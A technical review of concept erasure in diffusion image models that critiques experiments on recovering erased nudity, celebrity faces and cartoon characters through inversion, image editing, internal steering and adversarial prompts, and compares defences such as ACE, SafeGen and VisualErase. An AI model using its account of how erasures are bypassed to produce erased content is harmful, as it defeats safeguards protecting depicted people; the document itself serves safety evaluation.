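Each step therefore produces the next latent in the list, and the last step produces the picture. This works even if $\mu_\theta$ is a poor estimate. Suppose one number in the next latent should be 0.5, and $\sigma_t$ is 0.1. The stored noise is 1 if the original model estimates 0.4, and 3 if an erased model estimates 0.2, so both models end up at 0.5. A network with random weights would also reach 0.5, with larger stored noise.

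Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues designed the method for editing, where exact reconstruction is an advantage. They report that the method returns the input "up to machine precision" and imprints the picture on the stored noise more strongly than ordinary sampling would. They used 100 steps, so the stored noise contained about a hundred times as many numbers as the picture's latent, which is more than enough to hold a face.

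The match is slightly imperfect for two reasons. Encoding the picture into a latent and decoding it loses some detail, and many samplers add no noise in the last step, so the model's estimate determines the final latent. By then the noise has a weight of only about 0.03 on Stable Diffusion's schedule, so almost any denoiser would leave a face recognizable.

### Whether the published numbers fit

The cancellation is exact only if the same model computes and uses the stored noise with the same settings. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues specify that the prompt, guidance strength and starting step must match. With an empty prompt, guidance has no effect, so its strength doesn't need to match.

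Das and colleagues' results suggest that each erased model itself inverted the pictures it later reconstructed. Moderator changes weights throughout the network, while UCE changes only the matrices that process the prompt. If the original model had computed the stored noise, Moderator's reconstruction should have differed more from the picture than UCE's. But both have a pixel error of 12.20 on nudity. For each of the six public figures, at least two of the three erased models have pixel errors within 0.1 of each other, on a scale that runs to 887. Such close agreement is hard to explain unless the differences in weights cancelled out and the remaining error came from something the runs shared, such as the encoder or the resizing of the pictures.

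The original model's pixel errors on the public figures are 28 to 95 percent higher than those of the erased models, which agree with one another. Cancellation predicts no such gap, and the gap probably comes from the original model's runs rather than from erasure. When Das and colleagues reconstructed the same six people without erasure in a later comparison, LPIPS was 0.03 to 0.06 instead of 0.13 to 0.20. They also repeated the experiment with another inversion method, LEDITS++, and the original and erased models gave nearly identical results. For nudity, all four models had a pixel error of 10.83. The earlier gap may have come from a mismatch in settings, so it isn't good evidence that erasing a person helps a model reproduce that person's face.

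Das and colleagues conjecture that the methods rely too much on the prompt. This may well be true, but the experiment can't show it. In an appendix, they tested SafeGen and a preference-training method, both of which rely less on words, for erasing nudity. If reliance on text were the whole problem, these methods should have done better. Their pixel errors were 12.20 and 12.21, nearly the same as the original model's 12.19. Cancellation predicts this result, since it occurs regardless of which layers an erasure changes.

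### Pictures that a model has no reason to know

Deterministic inversion is a harder test because it encodes the picture in a single starting latent and stores no noise for the later steps, so the weights don't cancel algebraically. Rusanovsky and colleagues used it on a picture that no model could have memorized. They cut a photograph of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and used a model with churches erased to invert and regenerate the shuffled image. Then they put the patches back in order. The CLIP similarity to the word "church" fell by only 10 percent, although a classifier's score for "church" dropped from 0.99 to about 0.0001.

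Rusanovsky and colleagues see this as a concern for erasure, because a model that generalizes to such odd pictures may also keep traces of the erased concept. The result is also a reason to doubt reconstruction as a test of memory, since the model had never learned that particular jumble and the reconstruction came mostly from the latent.

The scrambled church is only moderate evidence, though, because the reconstruction was poor. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) was 15 decibels, compared with 26.3 for the intact church. Higher is better, and 20 decibels means a typical error of a tenth of the brightness range. The starting latent was also unusual, with a negative log-likelihood (a measure of how improbable it would be as random noise) of about 23,890. Random latents average about 23,250 with a standard deviation of about 90, so the sampler would practically never draw this one by chance.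 The intact church's latent scored 23,050, much closer to an ordinary draw. Rusanovsky and colleagues can therefore use this measure to distinguish a plausible picture from an implausible one, while Das and colleagues' test has no such measure.

The reconstructions of ordinary pictures, however, hardly differ between models. For garbage trucks, the original model's PSNR was 28.97, and the seven erased models' PSNRs were between 28.93 and 29.01. A detector found the truck in 82 percent of the original model's reconstructions and in 80 to 86 percent of the erased models'.

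Much stronger evidence comes from *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which found that a model trained only on dogs could reconstruct human faces, churches and galaxies by deterministic inversion. Tests of erased models have lacked this comparison with a generator that never learned the concept. Because such a generator can reconstruct a church, an erased model's ability to do the same is not evidence that the erasure failed.

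When Zhu and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise during denoising, the reconstructed human face gradually came to resemble a dog. Without added noise, the inverted latent determined the picture. As noise replaced the information in the latent, the output depended more on what the model had learned. A simple linear classifier could also distinguish the inverted latents of human faces from those of dogs with 97 percent accuracy, and those of churches from those of dogs with 99 percent, although the latents look almost like static.

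The dog model worked directly on the pixels of 256 by 256 images, so its results may not carry over exactly to Stable Diffusion. They matter less for DDPM inversion, because the algebra guarantees the reconstruction.

### Versions of the test in which the weights would matter

A small change would make the weights count. The original model could compute the stored noise and the erased model could use it. If $\theta^*$ denotes the original weights and $\theta$ the erased ones, the first step then misses its target by

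$$\mu_\theta(z_T) - \mu_{\theta^*}(z_T)$$

which is exactly what the erasure changed in the model's estimate at that point. Later steps add errors of their own and pass on some of the earlier ones. If the erased model's estimate changes by at most $K_t$ times any change in its input, and the two models' estimates for the same latent differ by at most $S_t$, the accumulated error $B_t$ obeys

$$B_{t-1} \le K_t B_t + S_t$$

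*Unifying Diffusion Models' Latent Space, with Applications to CycleDiffusion and Guidance* (Wu and De la Torre, 2022) derives a slightly looser bound of this kind for one model given two different prompts. The paper also reports an experiment with two models, in which a model trained on cats encoded photographs of cats and a model trained on dogs decoded them as dogs. The outputs largely kept the pose and setting. On a standard measure of structural similarity between input and output, where 1 is a perfect match, the results scored 0.557, compared with 0.423 for SDEdit.

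Applying the swap to erasure would help separate two explanations for a returning garbage truck. If UCE leaves the response to an empty prompt almost unchanged, $S_t$ is close to zero and the truck should come back intact, which would support Das and colleagues' view that the edit depends on words. If an erasure had changed how the model handles pictures of trucks, the change should be visible in the output. Weng and colleagues used this swap in one of their setups. It still wouldn't purely test whether the model remembers the truck, because the stored noise carries much of the picture and a change in $\mu_\theta$ may only damage that picture.

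Another option is to keep the experiment as it was and look at the stored noise instead of the output. In the numerical example above, the erased model needed noise of 3 where the original needed 1. Random noise that large is rare, so the size of the stored noise shows how unlikely the model would have been to produce the picture unaided. For the same list of latents, the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities is

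$$\log\frac{p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{erased}}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t\left(\|u_t^{\text{erased}}\|^2 - \|u_t^{\text{original}}\|^2\right)$$

The example's single step contributes $(9-1)/2 = 4$, so the original model would have been about 55 times as likely to take it. The list of latents should come from the ordinary noising process, as in Wu and De la Torre's method. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues draw the noise at each level independently, which makes editing easier but produces jumps between latents that almost never occur in ordinary sampling.

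To rule out general damage, researchers would also have to measure the stored noise for unrelated objects, such as French horns.

### Replacing a likeness with fresh noise

Das and colleagues proposed two remedies that leave the generator's weights unchanged. In one, they used SDEdit, which adds fresh random noise, to replace each public figure with an unspecified person. For the other, they built a tool called AntiMirror, which edits the face in a finished picture. The table gives the range over the six people.

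| Measure | No safeguard | SDEdit | AntiMirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face classifier | 0.97–1.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.23 |
| CLIP score | 0.23–0.26 | 0.11–0.17 | 0.22–0.27 |
| LPIPS | 0.03–0.06 | 0.37–0.61 | 0.28–0.40 |

The likenesses disappeared almost completely when SDEdit was used on an unerased model, but survived three methods of erasure when stored noise was used. In these experiments, how the noise was made mattered far more than whether the face had been erased from the model. The comparison is confounded, however, because SDEdit also had a prompt describing a different person. Running the original and erased models on the same randomly noised pictures with an empty prompt would isolate the effect of the noise and be a much better test of erasure than the one Das and colleagues ran.

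The description of SDEdit doesn't give the denoising strength, so it's hard to tell where on the noise schedule denoising began. LPIPS distances of up to 0.61 suggest that the strength was high. At Hugging Face's default of 0.8, the fine detail that distinguishes one face from another would be mostly gone, whereas the faces might well have survived at a much lower strength.

SDEdit changed far more than the face. It made some portraits look like hand-drawn cartoons and added a hat to one man. Longer prompts that described the clothes, pose and lighting preserved more of the picture, but someone would have to write one for every case.

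AntiMirror avoids this by working only on the face. It cuts the face out of the output and checks it with a detector for known people. If the detector finds a match, AntiMirror adjusts the outlines of features such as the eyes, nose and lips, generates a new face from them and blends it into the original background. The classifier still recognized one of the six people in 23 percent of the edited pictures, and each of the others in at most 5 percent. AntiMirror's LPIPS was lower than SDEdit's for every person, and the clothes and backgrounds stayed the same.

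AntiMirror suits a company that runs an image service, because it acts on the picture the user would receive, however the model produced it. So far it works only on faces, and it depends on a detector that someone might fool with carefully chosen noise. It also offers no protection once the weights are public, because anyone who has them can run the model without it, just as users could switch off the filter that came with the first Stable Diffusion.

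### Looking inside the erased model

Another approach is to intervene in the model's internal activations without supplying a picture. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Individual features are meant to be easier to interpret than the raw activations.

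For cats, Shi and colleagues started with pairs of prompts that described the same scene with either a cat or a dog. They recorded how the original model's features differed between the two prompts and looked for features where this difference shrank after erasure. They combined the original model's differences on 30 such features into one direction, then added it to the erased model's activations while that model generated new scenes. The direction was the same for every prompt and random seed, so it couldn't encode a particular picture. As a control, they added the same values to randomly chosen features.

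They applied six erasure methods to 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough images in which the original model generated the concept and the erased model didn't. They counted a concept as recovered if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than with random features and the difference was statistically significant.

| Concepts | Combinations tested | Recovered |
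|---|---|---|
| Objects and nudity | 28 | 26 |
| Painting styles | 19 | 5 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 9 |

These results are more varied than those of Das and colleagues, who recovered every concept. Under inversion, all three erased models reproduced R2-D2 intact. In the audit, the detector found Pikachu in none of the images from the UCE model and in 6 percent of those from the MACE model. A model can therefore reproduce a supplied picture of a character while showing little sign that it can generate one when its internals are perturbed. Differences in the characters and detectors used may explain some of this contrast.

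The low count for styles is partly due to the choice of direction. Adding the average difference between activations, without selecting features, restored the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner better than the sparse directions did. On objects it did much worse, with an average success rate of 20 percent compared with 68 percent for the sparse directions. A style may be spread over too many features for 30 of them to capture. Detectors can also mistake a texture for the concept, and some images classified as cats showed only patches of fur. All five recovered style results were for Georges Seurat, who painted in small dots. Two of them were checked, and the outcome was sensitive to whether the detector was offered "pointillism" as a rival label.

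The total of 40 recovered combinations is also generous, because Shi and colleagues tried two rules for choosing which layers to change and counted a success under either one. Separately, the rules gave 22 and 37. They also based some of their choices on results from the same test scenes. When they fixed the procedure in advance and generated new images from the UCE model with cats erased, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 (15 percent), down from 76 percent earlier, and in none of 48 with random features. Human raters, however, judged that 10 of 20 sampled images from this model showed a cat in the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 controls. On FLUX, a newer image generator, a pilot with one breed of dog gave 11 of 48 against 8 of 48, too small a difference to mean much.

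Even when a cat clearly appears, its source isn't certain. The direction comes from the original model, and Shi and colleagues found that it can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so it may supply part of what the erasure removed. But 30 features don't specify the shape of an ear or where the legs go in a new scene, so the erased model's remaining layers must supply much of that. Directions taken from a different concept produced the target in 4 percent of images on average, compared with 40 percent for the matching ones. For objects, this is better evidence of recovery than any reconstruction by DDPM inversion, because the erased model had no picture to copy.

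## Combining a supplied picture with a text prompt

A test can rule out copying from the supplied picture if that picture doesn't show the erased concept. Suppose a model whose concept of garbage trucks has been erased receives a photograph of an empty street and the prompt "a garbage truck". If a truck appears, the model must have generated it itself. If the photograph already shows a truck and the prompt only asks for snow, a truck in the output may be a copy. Most published experiments that combine a picture with a prompt start from a picture that already contains the concept.

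### A picture of the concept and a prompt for it

In *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 edited with ten erasure methods, including ESD, UCE, MACE and RECE. For their simplest baselines, they used one ordinary picture for each concept and gave each model the prompt alone, the picture alone, the prompt with random noise in place of a picture, and the prompt with the picture. The table shows how often a detector or classifier found the concept, averaged over the ten methods.

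| Test set | Prompt alone | Picture alone | Prompt and noise | Prompt and picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, main set | 24.3% | 9.0% | 10.5% | 27.7% |
| Nudity, optimized prompts | 21.3% | not given | 12.3% | 41.8% |
| Nudity, innocuous prompts | 2.7% | not given | 7.5% | 5.7% |
| Van Gogh's style | 59.6% | 0.0% | 26.2% | 37.2% |
| Churches | 26.4% | 15.2% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Parachutes | 19.0% | 83.2% | 15.4% | 69.2% |

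On the main nudity set, adding the picture raised the rate by only three points, partly because starting from a picture can itself lower the rate. Adding noise instead of a picture reduced the rate from 24.3 percent with the text prompt alone to 10.5 percent, probably because the denoiser treated some of the surviving grain as part of the image. A picture of the concept raised the rate 17 points above the noise result, slightly more than enough to offset that drop.

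The average also combines increases and decreases. Adding the picture raised the rate for eight of the ten methods, from an average of 12.9 percent to 20.8 percent. It lowered the rate for Forget-Me-Not and ConceptPrune, two weak erasure methods that still produced nudity in about 70 percent of images from the prompt alone. The picture adds little when a model already produces the concept on request.

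The picture added about 21 points on the set of optimized prompts, which other researchers had developed to get past Stable Diffusion's safety filter. Those prompts probably matched the picture better than prompts in the main set, which covers varied scenes. A prompt for a different scene can make the output less like the picture. Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it is consistent with the gain of only three points on the innocuous prompts.

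Liu and colleagues don't give the denoising strength for these baselines, so it's unclear how much of the picture the models could have copied. The results suggest the strength was well below 1, since replacing the picture with noise would have made little difference at a strength near 1.

The results also depend heavily on the picture supplied. For Van Gogh, the picture alone produced his style in no output from any of the ten models, even though the classifier counted an image as a success if he was among its ten most likely artists. The picture, which Stable Diffusion 2.1 had generated, may not have met that standard itself. If it didn't, it would have pulled the outputs away from his style, which would explain why adding it lowered the success rate from 59.6 to 37.2 percent. Liu and colleagues don't report how their classifiers scored the supplied pictures.

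### How naming a parachute changes the result

The parachute results show more clearly how the text prompt and the supplied picture interact. The table gives the rates for six of the methods. SPM trains a small add-on to the model, and AdvUnlearn trains against prompts designed to defeat the erasure.

| Method | Prompt alone | Prompt and noise | Picture alone | Prompt and picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
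| SPM | 24% | 22% | 96% | 88% |
| MACE | 2% | 4% | 92% | 72% |
| UCE | 2% | 2% | 90% | 60% |
| AdvUnlearn | 4% | 2% | 88% | 52% |
| RECE | 2% | 0% | 86% | 48% |
| ESD | 4% | 4% | 20% | 94% |

With the picture alone, nine of the ten methods had rates between 84 and 96 percent. Such different erasure methods would be unlikely to produce such similar rates if the result depended on what each model retained about parachutes. Copying the picture is a simpler explanation, and Liu and colleagues also observe that outputs from the picture alone often lacked variety.

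For seven of the ten methods, adding a prompt for a parachute made a parachute less likely to appear. With UCE, the rate fell from 90 to 60 percent. In an unerased model, the prompt should make a parachute more likely, since it agrees with the picture. The drop is fairly direct evidence that these erasures respond to words. It is stronger evidence than Das and colleagues' empty-prompt reconstructions, because here the prompt changed the outcome. Part of the drop could still come from other words in the prompts, which describe scenes that may not match the picture. Repeating the test with prompts for the same scenes without a parachute would separate the two effects.

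ESD doesn't fit this pattern. Naming the concept should make an ESD model avoid generating it, but adding the prompt raised the rate from 20 to 94 percent. ESD also had the lowest rate with the church picture alone, 4 percent, and the prompt raised that to 46 percent. This version of ESD may have changed how the model handles pictures without a prompt, while words such as "skydiver" and "sky" may have helped it complete the parachute. The published comparison doesn't include the original model on the same inputs, which would have helped to test this.

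### Editing a character who is already in the picture

In ordinary editing, the prompt often doesn't name the erased concept. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, give the example of a user who supplies a picture of Pikachu and asks the model to add sunglasses. An ESD model with Pikachu erased returned Pikachu wearing sunglasses. They argue that the erasure failed because nothing in the prompt triggered it, and they propose Anti-Editing Concept Erasure (ACE) to fix this.

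The paper compares ACE with ESD, SPM, AdvUnlearn, MACE and RECE on ten cartoon characters, using a separate model for each character and method. It lists only nine different names because Elsa appears twice, but its figures suggest that SpongeBob was the tenth. Stable Diffusion 3 generated 15 pictures of each character, which the erased models then edited.

The main editing method was LEDITS++, with 11 edits per picture, such as adding a hat or a necklace. It uses DDPM inversion to preserve the original picture and is designed to limit changes to the relevant area. The other method was MasaCtrl, which changes a character's pose or action while taking self-attention keys and values from the original picture. According to the supplement to *ACE*, the MasaCtrl prompts included the character's name, as in "Full body shot of Mickey Mouse running".

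The table gives the average CLIP similarity between the output and the name of the erased character. The first column is for images generated from prompts that name the character, without a supplied picture.

| Model | New images | LEDITS++ edits | MasaCtrl edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.301 | 0.308 | 0.312 |
| ESD | 0.227 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| SPM | 0.239 | 0.302 | 0.293 |
| MACE | 0.250 | 0.303 | 0.297 |
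| RECE | 0.176 | 0.300 | 0.238 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.166 | 0.310 | 0.245 |
| ACE | 0.175 | 0.274 | 0.196 |

The older erasures clearly work on new images, but with LEDITS++ none of them lowers the score by more than 0.008. The paper gives only average scores, so it doesn't show how often a character remained recognizable. The characters were already in the supplied pictures, so the models may simply have copied them.

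The LPIPS distances suggest that most of each picture was copied, as one would expect from an editor that uses stored noise. After LEDITS++ edits, outputs from the five older methods differed from the supplied pictures by only 0.011 to 0.066, and those from the original model by 0.063.

AdvUnlearn has the smallest distance, 0.011, and the highest CLIP score. Its models barely edited the pictures, and Wang and colleagues report that the models couldn't edit other characters either. A model that returns Pikachu unchanged, without adding the requested sunglasses, therefore appears to have the worst erasure. CLIP similarity alone doesn't distinguish this failure from a successful edit that keeps the character.

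RECE and AdvUnlearn do much better with MasaCtrl, reducing the score by about 0.07. A plausible reason is that the prompt includes the character's name, which would fit the results for most of the parachutes. But MasaCtrl also changes more of the picture, even with the original model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the name. Testing the same editor with and without the name would isolate that effect.

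### Why ACE trains the prediction without a prompt

With $p$ for the user's prompt, the formula for classifier-free guidance in the first section can be rearranged as

$$\tilde\epsilon = \alpha\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, p) - (\alpha - 1)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)$$

Since the guidance strength $\alpha$ is greater than 1, the prediction for the empty prompt has a negative weight, so anything added to that prediction pushes the final result in the opposite direction. This happens with any prompt, even one that doesn't name the erased concept.

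ACE makes use of this. Let $c$ be the name of the erased concept and $g$ the direction in which that name moves the original model's prediction:

$$g = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing)$$

ACE trains the prediction for the empty prompt to move towards the concept:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing) + \eta\,g$$

If the prediction for an unrelated prompt such as "sunglasses" stays as it was, the guided result becomes

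$$\tilde\epsilon_{\text{ACE}} = \tilde\epsilon_{\text{original}} - \eta\,(\alpha - 1)\,g$$

The minus sign means that asking for sunglasses now steers the image away from Pikachu. ACE also includes ESD's training target. The next table shows the total amount of $g$ in the guided prediction if each method met its targets exactly. It uses $\eta = 3$, as Wang and colleagues did, and a typical $\alpha$ of 7.5. Positive numbers are towards Pikachu.

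| Prompt | Original model | ESD | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pikachu" | +7.5 | −22.5 | −42 |
| "Sunglasses" | 0 | 0 | −19.5 |
| Empty prompt | 0 | 0 | +3 |

ESD does nothing when the prompt is "sunglasses", and ACE is meant to fix this. The larger push when the prompt names the character may also help explain why ACE performs better with MasaCtrl than with LEDITS++. These numbers are idealized because a trained network only approximates its targets and the full version of ACE adds a further correction.

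ACE is weak when the prompt is empty, because guidance then has no effect and leaves only the unconditional prediction, which ACE has moved towards the concept. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and their correction is partly meant to reduce it. They report no editing test with an empty prompt. In such a test, an ACE model might preserve a supplied Pikachu better than the original model does.

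A similar problem arises if training changes the predictions for other prompts. If the prediction for "sunglasses" also moved by $\eta g$, the two changes would add up to a push of $\eta g$ towards Pikachu. To prevent this, ACE includes a loss that keeps the predictions for 30 related concepts close to the original model's.

ACE trains the model to steer away from a character such as Pikachu rather than forget it. To do this, the model has to represent what adding the character would do to the picture. This can be a good way to control the output of an editing service, but a lower CLIP score after editing isn't evidence that the weights no longer contain knowledge of the character.

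The push may also be weakest when a supplied picture shows the concept most clearly. Wang and colleagues relate $g$ to the gradient of a probability:

$$g = -\sigma_t\,\nabla_{z_t}\log p(c \mid z_t)$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the noise level. If a lightly noised picture obviously shows Pikachu, then $p(c \mid z_t)$ is already close to 1 and hardly changes when the latent changes slightly, so $g$ should be close to zero. With more noise, the identity becomes uncertain and $g$ can grow. ACE should therefore do little at low denoising strengths. The published tests don't vary the strength, so they can't confirm this.

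### How well the remedy works, and what it costs

ACE reduces the CLIP score from 0.308 to 0.274 with LEDITS++ and from 0.312 to 0.196 with MasaCtrl. The new images it generates, in which the character is mostly gone, average 0.175. If that average is a rough floor, ACE achieves about a quarter of the possible reduction with LEDITS++ and 85 percent of it with MasaCtrl. The LEDITS++ average could mean that a quarter of the pictures lost the character entirely, or that most of them lost a few features. ACE also changes the pictures more, with an LPIPS distance of 0.168, compared with 0.063 for the original model.

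Wang and colleagues added the parts of ACE one at a time to see what each contributes. The complete method, called "with correction", subtracts the direction of a randomly chosen related character from the target for the empty prompt, so that erasing Pikachu doesn't also affect similar characters.

| Version | Erased character, LEDITS++ edits | Other characters, LEDITS++ edits | Other characters, new images |
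|---|---|---|---|
| ESD target only | 0.301 | 0.305 | 0.246 |
| With empty-prompt target | 0.285 | 0.305 | 0.283 |
| With related concepts held in place | 0.274 | 0.300 | 0.254 |
| With correction | 0.274 | 0.303 | 0.295 |

Training the prediction for the empty prompt causes the first clear drop in the CLIP score for editing, from 0.301 to 0.285, which supports the argument from the guidance formula. Holding the related concepts in place improves the erasure further but makes new images of other characters worse. The correction then restores most of that quality without weakening the erasure in editing. It raises the CLIP score for those characters to 0.295, compared with 0.301 for the original model.

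CLIP doesn't measure all the side effects of erasure, because an image of Mickey Mouse can remain recognizable while its details change. On new images of other characters, ACE's outputs have an LPIPS distance of 0.196 from the original model's, compared with 0.107 for SPM and 0.134 for MACE. For painting styles, the distances are 0.126 for ACE, 0.074 for SPM and 0.051 for RECE. ACE removes more than these methods, but it also changes other characters and styles more.

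The test on other characters also somewhat favors ACE, because all ten are on the list of 30 that ACE uses during training to protect related concepts. The ten test artists are on the corresponding list for styles. The results therefore provide little evidence about characters that aren't on the list. On a broader set of 1,000 captions of everyday scenes, FID after character erasure was 62.13 for ACE and 62.00 for the original model, and the CLIP scores were 0.3112 and 0.3119. General image quality seems almost unaffected, but everyday scenes seldom contain cartoon characters, so the effect on unlisted characters is still unknown.

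### A picture with nothing to copy

When the input is an empty street, even a perfect copy contains no garbage truck. This makes it easier to estimate how often the classifier would find a garbage truck in the output of a model never trained on them. That rate should be close to the classifier's false positive rate on the unedited street pictures. The estimate isn't exact, because a model that knows about garbage and about trucks might combine the two well enough to fool the classifier.

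At a low denoising strength, a picture of an empty street makes every model look unable to draw trucks, while a picture of a truck causes the opposite problem. In the earlier two-image example, what survives of the supplied picture at strength 0.75 favors the supplied scene by a factor of about 160,000. If the prompt makes the original model favor a truck by 1,000 to 1, the model would still add a truck less than 1 percent of the time. At strength 0.9, the factor is only about 20, and the same model would add a truck 98 percent of the time. A test with a harmless picture is therefore informative only at strengths where the original model can make the requested change.

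Liu and colleagues' noise baseline comes close to this test for objects. Random noise contains no parachute, so any parachute in the output came from the model. The average rate was 15.4 percent, slightly below the 19.0 percent for the prompt alone, and for UCE both rates were 2 percent. So supplying an image didn't by itself weaken the erasure. The models produced many more parachutes only when the image showed one. However, the paper describes this input inconsistently, as a "noised image" in one place and a randomly initialized one in another. If it was a noised version of the parachute picture, the test wouldn't rule out copying. Either way, photographs of empty skies would be a better control than noise, because they look like pictures people might edit.

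The innocuous nudity prompts are an exception, with the rate rising from 2.7 percent without noise to 7.5 percent with it. Most of that rise comes from three weak erasures, and the detector may also have misread some grainy outputs.

The supplement to *ACE* reports an inpainting test for nudity rather than objects. The test used 200 generated pictures of people and counted nudity detections after inpainting. The unedited pictures already produced some detections, so the last column subtracts them.

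| Pictures | Detections per 100 pictures | Above the unedited pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 30.0 | 0 |
| Original model | 81.2 | 51.2 |
| SPM | 55.5 | 25.5 |
| ACE | 39.8 | 9.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 37.5 | 7.5 |

These numbers count detections, not pictures, and one picture can produce several. With the unedited pictures as the baseline in place of a never-trained model, the recovery measure from earlier is about 50 percent for SPM, 19 percent for ACE and 15 percent for AdvUnlearn. Copying from the supplied pictures can't easily explain detections above that baseline, so SPM's result is good evidence that its weights could still produce much of what it was supposed to erase. Subtracting the baseline is only approximate, because inpainting can also remove something that the detector had flagged in the original picture.

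The erasures had been trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers transferred them to a separate inpainting model, so they could compare only methods that allow this transfer. SPM's result may therefore partly reflect an imperfect transfer.

AdvUnlearn did almost nothing to remove a cartoon character from a supplied picture with LEDITS++, but it was the most effective method at preventing the model from adding nudity to a picture during inpainting. This could happen if its erasure responds to words, since the inpainting prompts asked for the new content and the LEDITS++ prompts didn't need to name the character. However, AdvUnlearn's models also had trouble with ordinary edits. If they ignored many of the inpainting prompts, they would get a low nudity count without having specifically erased nudity. Asking the same models to add a hat or change the color of a coat would show how much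 of the result comes from this general weakness.

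## Erasure methods that act on images as well as words

A model trained only on dogs can rebuild a photograph of a church, so erasing garbage trucks from a model would not stop it from rebuilding a supplied picture of one. Preventing this requires either training the model to process pictures of the erased concept differently from other pictures or intervening from outside the model. SafeGen and VisualErase retrain the denoiser on noised pictures of the erased concept, while IRECE intervenes during generation. Their developers did not test any of the three methods on randomly noised or partly masked pictures.

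### SafeGen's mosaic

In *SafeGen*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) try to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4 from generating nudity, whatever the prompt. They change only the self-attention layers, which don't take the text as a direct input. They train on 100 sets of three images: an explicit picture, the same picture with a thick mosaic over the nudity, and an ordinary photograph of people.

SafeGen's training adds the same noise to the explicit latent and its mosaic version, then gives the denoiser the noisy explicit latent with an empty prompt. The usual target, the added noise, would teach the denoiser to restore the explicit picture. SafeGen adds the difference between the explicit and mosaic latents to that target, so removing the predicted noise leaves the mosaic. For the ordinary photograph, the target is just the added noise. The loss for the ordinary photograph has nine times the weight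 of the loss for the explicit one, to protect harmless images.

Training with an empty prompt creates a problem for ordinary generation because guidance gives the empty-prompt prediction a negative weight. ACE uses this effect, but here changing that prediction alone would push images away from the mosaic. At a guidance strength of 7.5, images move towards the mosaic only if the prediction with a prompt changes at least 87 percent as much as the empty-prompt prediction. SafeGen can meet this condition because both predictions pass through the same self-attention layers.

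Across four sets of text prompts, SafeGen reduced the number of exposed body parts that a detector found by 92.7 to 99.4 percent compared with the original model. On the largest set, the count fell from 4,533 to 27. Other researchers later measured smaller reductions. In *AEGIS* (2026), detections fell from 252 to 44, a drop of 83 percent, and UCE did nearly as well with 51. *SafeGuider* (2025) reports removal rates of 59 to 92 percent on several sets of adversarial prompts.

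Li and colleagues leave image-to-image models to future work, although they train SafeGen on the kind of input that image-to-image translation produces. Other tests provide little evidence. SafeGen failed in some cases when the original model began the image, but nobody reported how often. It also reproduced supplied images under DDPM inversion, as almost any model would.

### How VisualErase redirects a noisy picture

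*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a plausible alternative picture instead of a mosaic. A Van Gogh becomes a realistic image of the same scene, a celebrity's photograph gets an invented face, and a nude figure gets clothes. The researchers make these alternatives with ordinary image-to-image translation and inpainting. For faces and nudity, they restore the original pixels outside the edited area, so the two images differ only where the concept was.

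Training adds random noise to the source picture at a random step, exactly as SDEdit would. It then sets a target that makes the denoiser's estimate of the clean image equal the counterpart:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\left(z^{\text{source}} - z^{\text{counterpart}}\right)$$

SafeGen's target has a similar form, but its published version leaves out the factor from the noise schedule. On Stable Diffusion's schedule, that factor is about 1.4 at strength 0.25, 0.6 at 0.5 and 0.12 at 0.9. VisualErase therefore changes the target most when the supplied picture is clearest, which is when an ideal denoiser would copy it, and changes it little when noise hides the picture.

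The denoiser learns this target both with the source's prompt and with an empty prompt. If both predictions match the target, guidance has no difference between them to amplify. A third loss, counterpart retention, keeps the model's predictions on noised counterparts close to the original model's.

Training covers single denoising steps, while a sampler takes many. If denoising started at strength 0.75 with a deterministic sampler and every prediction met the target, the source would still make up about 40 percent of the picture in the latent at strength 0.5, and 17 percent at 0.25. Such blends never appear in training, so how well the erasure works on them depends on how well the model generalizes.

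The main test with images used inverted latents. *TINA+* (2026) inverts images with an empty prompt and penalizes implausible paths. It includes the penalty because searching only for accurate reconstruction can produce recognizable images even from a randomly initialized model. The table shows how often the concept returned under this test.

| Concept | Original model | ESD | STEREO | VisualErase |
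|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 76% | 60% | 46% | 0% |
| One celebrity | 100% | 96% | 94% | 6% |
| Nudity, strict evaluation | 42.4% | 39.0% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Nudity, NudeNet detector | 100% | 86.4% | 97.5% | 19.5% |

When the prompt named the concept, VisualErase also reduced the rate at which Van Gogh's style appeared from 76 percent to zero and the rate for the celebrity's likeness from 100 percent to zero. The Van Gogh test had only 50 cases, so the true rate could still be several percent.

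The two rows for nudity differ because NudeNet, a widely used detector, also flags blurred patches, armor and covered bodies. The strict evaluation combines NudeNet with a vision-language model and counts only images with recognizable anatomy. On 83 labeled images, it raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 explicit ones, so it may miss some cases where nudity returns. Both measures still show a large drop.

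The method's resistance depends on which prompts are used in training and which layers are changed. Training only with the source's prompt left a return rate of 66 percent for Van Gogh, while training only with an empty prompt reduced it to 2 percent. This supports Das and colleagues' conjecture about reliance on prompts much more directly than their own reconstructions did. With the full training objective, changing only the cross-attention keys and values, the matrices UCE edits, left a return rate of 46 percent. Changing only self-attention reduced it to zero, although adversarial prompts then recovered the style in 3 of 50 cases. The full method changes both kinds of attention layer for styles and faces.

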